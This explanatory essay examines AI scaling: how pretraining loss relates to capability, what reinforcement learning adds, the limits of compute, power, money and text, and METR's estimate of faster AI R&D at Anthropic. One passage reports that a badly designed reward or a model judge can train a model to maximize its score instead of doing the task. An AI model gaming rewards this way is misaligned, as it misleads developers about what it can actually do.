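According to IT之家, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25, so most of those Claude models used less than five times as much compute. If their losses were much lower than those of Anthropic's earlier models, better data and methods probably account for much of the drop. Raschka has asked to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training compute instead of dates.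 The steep fall would come mainly from compute if all 13 models lay near one smooth curve, and mainly from better training if the 2026 models lay well below the curve through the older ones.

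## Whether capability follows loss or comes from reinforcement learning

A lower pretraining loss matters to users only if the model also gets better at tasks, which it usually does in controlled experiments. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them throughout training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On some tests, such as MMLU, all the models scored near chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved.

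Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this match the "perplexity-capability correspondence" in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They take it from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which it held even between models with different designs and tokenizers, and they assume it rather than test it. It holds only if the models learned from the same data. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels could have the same average loss on a mixed test but be good at different things, so the correspondence may not hold between models built years apart.

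### From loss to test scores

Even with the same data, scores on a single test are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the difficulty to the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. The model gets a mark if it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. With invented numbers:

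| | Right option | Most tempting wrong option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 |

The larger model assigns the right option five times the probability that the smaller model does, as its lower loss would suggest, but its answer is marked wrong because the probability of a wrong option rose even more. Pretraining loss does not directly measure the probabilities of the wrong options.

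Schaeffer's group measured the effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

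An Apple study skips the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute with

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy (rescaled so that guessing scores zero), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −log Q:

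| Compute | −log Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 87% |

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening near the top, although the formula contains no abrupt change. Someone who tested only the first two models might conclude that scaling hardly helped, or that it had stopped helping if they tested only the last two.

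Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers also argue that predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss is less reliable than predicting accuracy directly from compute, because the errors of the two steps add up.

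These forecasts are much better than one would expect from the earlier finding that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably. That figure comes from 46 tasks in a single set of experiments by Gadre and colleagues (2024), so other models and tests may behave differently. Poor tuning may also explain some of the difference. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in their small models when they used 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one. But the forecasts extrapolated by only a factor of 6.7, and the Apple models had no reinforcement learning.

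Forecasts of this kind also cover only abilities that someone already knows how to test. They therefore can't rule out nost's worry that the abilities people really want depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. If so, every benchmark could improve as forecast without anyone getting closer to general intelligence. He published the essay raising this worry as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it.

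OpenAI's experience in mathematics is evidence against the worry that new abilities depend on reductions in loss too small to measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that major results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904. The difference of about 0.14 is easy to measure, so however much lower loss contributed to those results, they didn't depend on an undetectable reduction, though other abilities still could.

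### Equal loss, unequal ability

The laboratory correspondence between loss and capability no longer holds once developers add large amounts of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan showed this in December 2026 by comparing pretraining loss with Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest account of the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). As with the loss curves, losses are comparable only within a company.

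| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts recent progress at about 15 points a year on its own version of the index. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in eight months, about the industry's normal pace, with no change in loss.

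GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of OpenAI's four older models but scored below both reasoning models. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that Kaplan thinks loss gives a rough lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Developers could also make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining.

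The same table also contains good evidence for pretraining. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and it beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss only 0.028 lower. Some of that gain may come from newer post-training, but it equals eight months of normal progress, which is far from a failure. GPT-4.5 looked bad because o1 had already gained 15.5 points without a better base model. GPT-4.5 also did worse on some work that customers cared about. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it weaker at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which scores four points lower on the index.

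Capability also sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index nearly doubled from about 8 points a year. It notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though OpenAI didn't release the first version of o1 until that September.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but the index did not speed up to match. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even with no progress in reinforcement learning, but the index rose by only 27. This seems to count against Pachocki's expectation that each reduction in loss will be worth more as loss approaches its floor.

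But the comparison depends heavily on the index having an even scale, which it may not have. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a one-point gain near 170 on the index might reflect a much larger increase in capability than one near 130.

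METR has suggested another explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Reinforcement learning may have improved this skill quickly in 2024 and 2025, then more slowly once most of the easy gains were gone. In that case, better pretraining could have become the main source of progress without any visible change in the index. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody has published the data that would settle it.

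Pachocki thinks pretraining is still the more fundamental stage, because reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model already has. This argument depends on whether reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities or also adds new ones.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Suppose the task is to add up the first 100 odd numbers. The answer is 10,000. One common method, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works roughly like this:

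1. The model writes several complete solutions, say eight, choosing each token according to its own probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with 10,000 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose two of the eight are right.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward. The right attempts now have +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. Gradient descent makes every token in the right attempts more likely, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.
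5. The model moves on to other problems, and later attempts come from the changed model.

The update in step 4 is nearly the same calculation as in pretraining. Pretraining raises the log-probability of the next token in a human text, while step 4 raises or lowers the log-probability of tokens the model wrote itself, with a weight that depends on success.

The objective is different. In pretraining, a model does best if its probabilities match the data, including people's mistakes, as in the chess example. Reinforcement learning instead maximises

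the sum over all attempts of (probability of the attempt × its reward)

and the best possible score requires the model to be right every time. It can use a method that no human would write down, and it gains nothing by remembering how people go wrong.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. A network with random parameters would hardly ever write a correct solution, so developers start from a pretrained model. A better pretrained model gets useful feedback on harder problems, which is one way that lower pretraining loss can make reinforcement learning work better.

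*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the cleanest published demonstration of gains from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training it began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, although the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. Because the comparison starts from a single base model, it avoids the main weakness of Kaplan's table, which compares finished models from the same company that may differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

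### Drawing abilities out or adding them

A jump from 15.6% to 71.0% may only mean that the model more often solves problems it could already solve. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The share of problems solved within k attempts is called pass@k.

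This can change the ranking. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first 95% of the time but no longer try the approach that occasionally solved the second.

| | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

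Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. In one comparison on 30 AIME problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each, the trained model solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's answers widened that range.

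Given enough attempts, a base model may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked the written solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid ones for most. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the working and the answer were right, with another model as the judge. On AIME the trained model then stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed, so some of the base model's apparent ability seems to have been guesswork.

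Another reply is that the models Yue's group tested hadn't trained for long enough, or on varied enough problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed every time, even with many attempts, and the trained model succeeded reliably. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics that it could already do, the range of solvable problems narrowed, much as Yue and colleagues had found. (The starting model had itself learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, so this wasn't a test of a raw base model.)

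In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model became better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. In this artificial setting, at least, the model learned this skill from its own attempts but not from ordinary next-token training on correct solutions to the same kind of problem.

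Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense no solution is ever absent from the base model. But if a proof has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole proof is about 10^−46, far too low for it ever to turn up in sampling. Suppose reinforcement learning raises that to 10% by rewarding the model for easier problems first and then for harder ones built from the same steps. It would be misleading to say that the training drew out a latent ability, though that would be a fair description if the probability had started at 2%. Most of Yue's problems were ones the base model could already solve occasionally. The best evidence that reinforcement learning can also make practically unreachable solutions common comes from puzzles. Outsiders can't tell which description fits the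 mathematics that models produced in 2026, because the companies haven't published how often the base models would have found the same arguments.

The line between pretraining and reinforcement learning is also becoming less clear. Pachocki grants that new algorithms can blur it, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that developers could respond to a limit on pretraining loss by moving next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage.

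### How the returns scale

The early gains from reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training a model, because developers had been spending so little on it that they could multiply the amount many times before it made much difference. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated that they had already scaled it up about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training cost. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total by a million.

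Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate how much such an increase improves performance. Raising o1's AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation when the model thought for longer, but about 10,000 times as much when OpenAI used the computation for reinforcement learning. He concluded that a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning brings roughly the gain that a hundredfold increase in pretraining used to bring. The estimate relies on very few charts, mostly about one contest, and assumes the method stays the same. It is still convincing as a warning that the pace of progress in 2024 and 2025 came partly from a low starting point.

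*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, is a more systematic study. It took more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics chips. Instead of a power law, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, if M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1, a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% reaches 45% after 10,000 chip-hours and 57% after 100,000. The next 900,000 add less than three points, bringing it to just under 60%.

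The curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, predicted the rest well. It also let the researchers distinguish changes that raise the ceiling on performance from changes that only help a model reach it sooner. Many popular tricks only helped models reach the ceiling sooner. Larger models had higher ceilings, and so did models that could write longer solutions.

So reinforcement learning does plateau if developers keep the same model, method and problems. But the ceiling in this study applies to one distribution of problems, and developers can add harder ones or start from a better base model. If the ceiling depends on the base model, improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning add to each other's effects, which fits the large gains of 2026, when both were improving. Krajewski and colleagues found a related pattern in models without reinforcement learning, where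 those with more pretraining compute gained more from extra attempts at programming problems.

### What a reward can teach

In the example with eight attempts, the model might write 10,000 tokens per attempt and receive one reward for each. If it is right half the time, each reward carries one bit of information. If it is right 1% of the time, a reward carries 0.08 bits on average. Predicting a text of the same length at a loss of 2.0 nats per token gives the model about 29,000 bits of new information. In his essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, Ord estimates that it provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than prediction does.

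This exaggerates the disadvantage, because most of those 29,000 bits concern choices of phrase and other details that nobody needs, while the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. But the reward is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of an attempt were good. If an attempt contains a blunder that doesn't affect the answer, step 4 makes the blunder more likely along with everything else, and only many more attempts will correct this.

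Reinforcement learning gives a model little information, so it would be a slow way to teach a subject such as organic chemistry from nothing. The small amount of information may also limit how much the model changes. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well when they trained only a tiny add-on to the network as when they adjusted all the parameters. One would expect this if the training mostly selects among skills the network already has.

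Reinforcement learning is also limited by how well answers can be graded. A program can check a sum, run a test on a piece of code or verify a formal proof, but it can't determine whether a business plan is sound or a novel is any good. Developers can use another model as the judge, but training may then produce answers that score higher without being better. Grading programs can have loopholes too. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and Kaplan, as reported by 机器之心, says that a single badly designed reward can train a model to maximize the score instead of doing the task.

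Capability indices may make gains look broader than they are. A benchmark needs questions that a computer can mark easily, and those are also the easiest tasks to train on. A model could gain 20 points on such an index and improve much less at work that nobody can mark. But mathematics and programming are important in their own right, and AI research includes a lot of work with measurable results, such as making a training run faster.

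### What becomes of the objection to loss

Lunt argued that a model trained to predict everything would waste its capacity and stall, and that later training couldn't repair the damage. The forecast of a plateau now looks weak. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI achieved more than a year's worth of normal progress with almost no change in loss, and DeepSeek more than quadrupled a base model's score on a hard contest by training it on its own attempts. Even if indiscriminate pretraining had damaged these models, it left them with a lot that training on a better objective could use.

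Lunt's underlying complaint holds up better. If matching human text were a good enough goal, developers would have had little reason to add a different one. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's most serious attempt in 2025 to improve mainly through better prediction, and a model with a worse base and more reinforcement learning outperformed it. Lunt had also made an exception for objective judgements, where reinforcement learning has worked best.

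A defender of prediction can answer that every model in Kaplan's table began with pretraining, and that the breakthroughs in mathematics came only after loss had fallen to 0.76. OpenAI could run two experiments to test how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed. It could apply its latest reinforcement learning to the base model of GPT-4o and test the resulting model on the open problems that its newest models have solved. It could also let the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra try the same problems many thousands of times without any reinforcement learning.

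## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

OpenAI's recent gains took a great deal of compute, whether they came mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Because scaling exponents are small, the next gains will take several times more compute. Developers can keep making gains only as long as they can keep multiplying their chips, text and money, or find methods that need less of each.

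### Chips, power and building time

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, a rate that multiplies it about 3,000 times every five years. Global AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an estimate from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported by the blogger stephenvantran (2026). At those rates, the largest training run's share of world capacity rises by half each year. If the largest run used 5% of capacity, the largest run about seven years later would need all of it, so the two rates can't both last.

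The pace of construction has already limited one generation of models. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of hundredfold increases in compute, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, but it used less compute than GPT-4.5. The publication Transformer explained in late 2025 that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied roughly half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, seemed big enough for the whole run.

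A hundredfold larger model every two years was unrealistic in You's view, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. He thought one every three years might be feasible, since that would require about fivefold growth a year. He expected no new training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

Power sets a harder limit. The AI Index puts the data centres' consumption at 29.6 gigawatts. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year (an assumption roughly in line with past progress), consumption would grow 2.4-fold a year and reach nearly 400 gigawatts in three years. That is about four-fifths of average US electricity use. Nobody builds power stations that fast, so growth in capacity will probably slow before the end of the decade unless chip efficiency improves much faster.

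Scarcity could also raise prices. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, discusses Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute might become ten or more times as expensive because AI companies are bidding for so much of it. For a developer with a fixed budget, a tenfold price rise would cancel about 17 months of compute growth at a rate of fivefold per year.

### Who pays

If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, as Lohn assumed, then a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $5 billion at the same price per operation. If compute kept growing fivefold a year for another two and a half years, the cost would reach about $280 billion. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, so the true figures are lower, but halving the price of compute offsets only about five months of growth at that rate.

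So far, revenue has kept up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the speed-up came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

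For example, if one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Such growth has to end soon, because revenue of $100 billion that grew eightfold a year would exceed the output of the world economy in less than four years.

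The companies are also borrowing against revenue they don't yet have, and the Bank of England warned about this in 2026. Borrowing is riskier when the financing is circular, for example when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If the customer's sales fall short, the supplier can lose both its investment and its orders.

A financial crisis could therefore stop the growth in compute even if every scaling law held. That halt would not show that making models larger no longer improved them, though people would probably take it that way.

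### The supply of text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough to train on, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so some developers may already be close.

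How long the text lasts depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. Chinchilla used 20. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on a post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, makes guesses of 60 and 120 for recent models that send each token to only some of their parameters (counting just the parameters in use). Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the rest is arithmetic:

| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 10^27 FLOP | Compute at which 300 trillion tokens run out | Years from 10^27 FLOP at fivefold growth |
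|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.0 |
| 60 | 100 trillion | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 |
| 120 | 141 trillion | 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.9 |

Text could thus become scarce within a year or two of the first training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Doubling the supply of text would let compute grow fourfold at the same ratio of text to parameters. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about ten months. These numbers exclude video, private documents and everything models learn through reinforcement learning.

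### What a repeated token is worth

Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023. They treated U different tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, as equivalent to a smaller amount of new text:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. Under this formula, repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm.

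Lovelace and colleagues found that it does do harm. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 16 passes over between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as if they were new, then adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. P is a fitted constant, and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. Each extra pass over the text reduces the third term by less than the previous pass did, but adds the same amount to the penalty. Eventually the penalty grows by more than the third term falls, and the loss begins to rise. A larger model reaches that point sooner because it can memorise more. In the full version of the formula, which has three more constants, each pass adds more to the penalty than the one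 before.

This changes how a developer should spend compute when text is short. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and trained the model that each formula recommended:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes over the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues (full version) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

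The best use of the same compute was to train a model three times as large as Chinchilla's formula recommended, with less than a third as many passes over the data.

They also found that strong weight decay, the technique that helped Kim and colleagues, cuts P by about 70%. In the simplest formula, the best number of passes for a given model is proportional to P^(−1/(1+b)). If b is 0.366, the refitted Chinchilla value, and nothing else changes, a 70% cut in P makes the best number of passes 2.4 times as large. This gain is useful for a change to one setting, but modest compared with compute that grows fivefold a year. The experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the text that frontier models train on, so the constants may not hold at that scale.

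### Text that models write

Synthetic text has no fixed supply, but generating it takes compute. A model with N parameters uses about 2 × N operations to generate a token, a third of what it takes to train a model of that size on the token. If a developer keeps only one in ten generated tokens, each kept token takes about 20 × N operations to produce, more than three times the compute needed to train on it.

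Using compute this way makes sense when a program can check the results, as with AlphaProof's 100 million generated proofs. It is riskier for ordinary prose, because no program can pick out the good tenth. Yuan and colleagues also found that generated text disrupts the connections between parts of a document. Synthetic data therefore relieves the shortage mainly in mathematics and programming, which are also subjects where human text is scarcest. Lovelace and colleagues note that text collections in specialised fields are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could use.

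### How little compute some leading models used

Better methods reduce the need for all these inputs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had been overestimating the compute used to train Claude. He said most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and he attributed a large part of recent progress to better algorithms. According to backslashN, the compute figure includes reinforcement learning.

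At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 to 2.5 × 10^27 by early 2026. Most of Anthropic's models used less than a twenty-fifth of that. A few much larger models may be keeping the trend going. Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, to have used more, and he guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26. Alternatively, outsiders may have overestimated other companies' compute too, since nearly all of them keep it secret. In that case, compute has grown more slowly than fivefold a year, and better methods explain more of the progress that people attributed to scale.

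Either way, the disclosure counts against the view that capability comes only from larger training runs. It also gives less reason to worry about the cost of the next gain, because a developer that needs less compute for today's models has more room to scale up. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier forecast.

Frontier AI is still expensive. At GPT-4's price per operation, 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million, about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Much of the rest goes on serving customers and on experiments to find better methods. Companies use a great deal of compute to test which training recipes work, according to You's comments to the publication Transformer. Because finding more efficient algorithms partly depends on having chips for these experiments, a chip shortage would probably slow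 both algorithmic progress and the growth of compute.

Compute can also disappoint without good methods. Transformer reports that Grok 4, on which xAI spent very heavily, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people blamed a lack of algorithmic improvements. Lohn commented that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

### Falling prices and new abilities

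The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

This fall in price is for a fixed level of quality, so it doesn't answer the objection that further gains cost too much, although it is sometimes taken to. Suppose the best model today does a task for $10. If the price falls 13-fold each year, the same quality will cost 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. But if next year's best model does a harder task for $30, anyone who wants the new ability will pay three times what the best model costs today.

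The price per question also excludes most of the cost of developing the first model with a given capability. Many cheap models are distilled from frontier models, so falling prices depend on frontier spending and can't replace it.

Cheap models indirectly help developers train frontier models. They bring in customers, whose money pays for training. They also make it cheaper to filter text or grade attempts at problems, if an older level of ability is good enough. Reinforcement learning on the hardest problems benefits less, because the frontier model itself has to generate the attempts.

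### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI systems speed up the search for better methods, efficiency could improve faster just as chips and text run short. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment's design. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, test scores, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

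METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's capability index, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The estimate also depends on when the speed-up is assumed to have begun. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports an earlier analysis by Anthropic in which growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if the speed-up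 began with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

The speed-up is easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up, which excluded these models, had been 1.7.

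METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the pace of Anthropic's progress to double. Compute may still have driven much of that progress both before and after October 2025, but something else must have improved to explain the speed-up. A METR employee, speaking personally in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, named gains in compute efficiency as "one very large component".

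METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

In informal polls, employees gave a much higher estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered this very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs to finish, unchanged, the work as a whole would go twice as fast. Further gains would then have to come mostly from speeding up that 45%.

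Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. METR likewise heard that AI mostly assisted researchers.

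METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. This is the best available reason to think the shortages above are not yet urgent, but it is not a strong one, because METR changed its view of the limits several times during the study and warned that it might have missed some.

Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster.

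METR's estimate could be too high because the capability index favours tasks that are easy to mark, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if automating research continues to speed up progress.

### How long a fall in loss would take

These growth rates can be turned into a rough timetable. Take OpenAI's loss on its own code, about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and assume:

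- The irreducible loss is 0.50, which leaves 0.26 to remove.
- The compute exponent is 0.178, from the refitted Chinchilla formula, and stays fixed.
- Training compute grows fivefold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year.
- The company puts all of this into pretraining, and finds enough text.

Halving the reducible loss would lower the total loss to 0.63 and require 49 times the effective compute. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so this would take ln(49)/ln(15), or 1.4 years.

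| Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Years to go from 0.76 to 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.4 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 1.9 |
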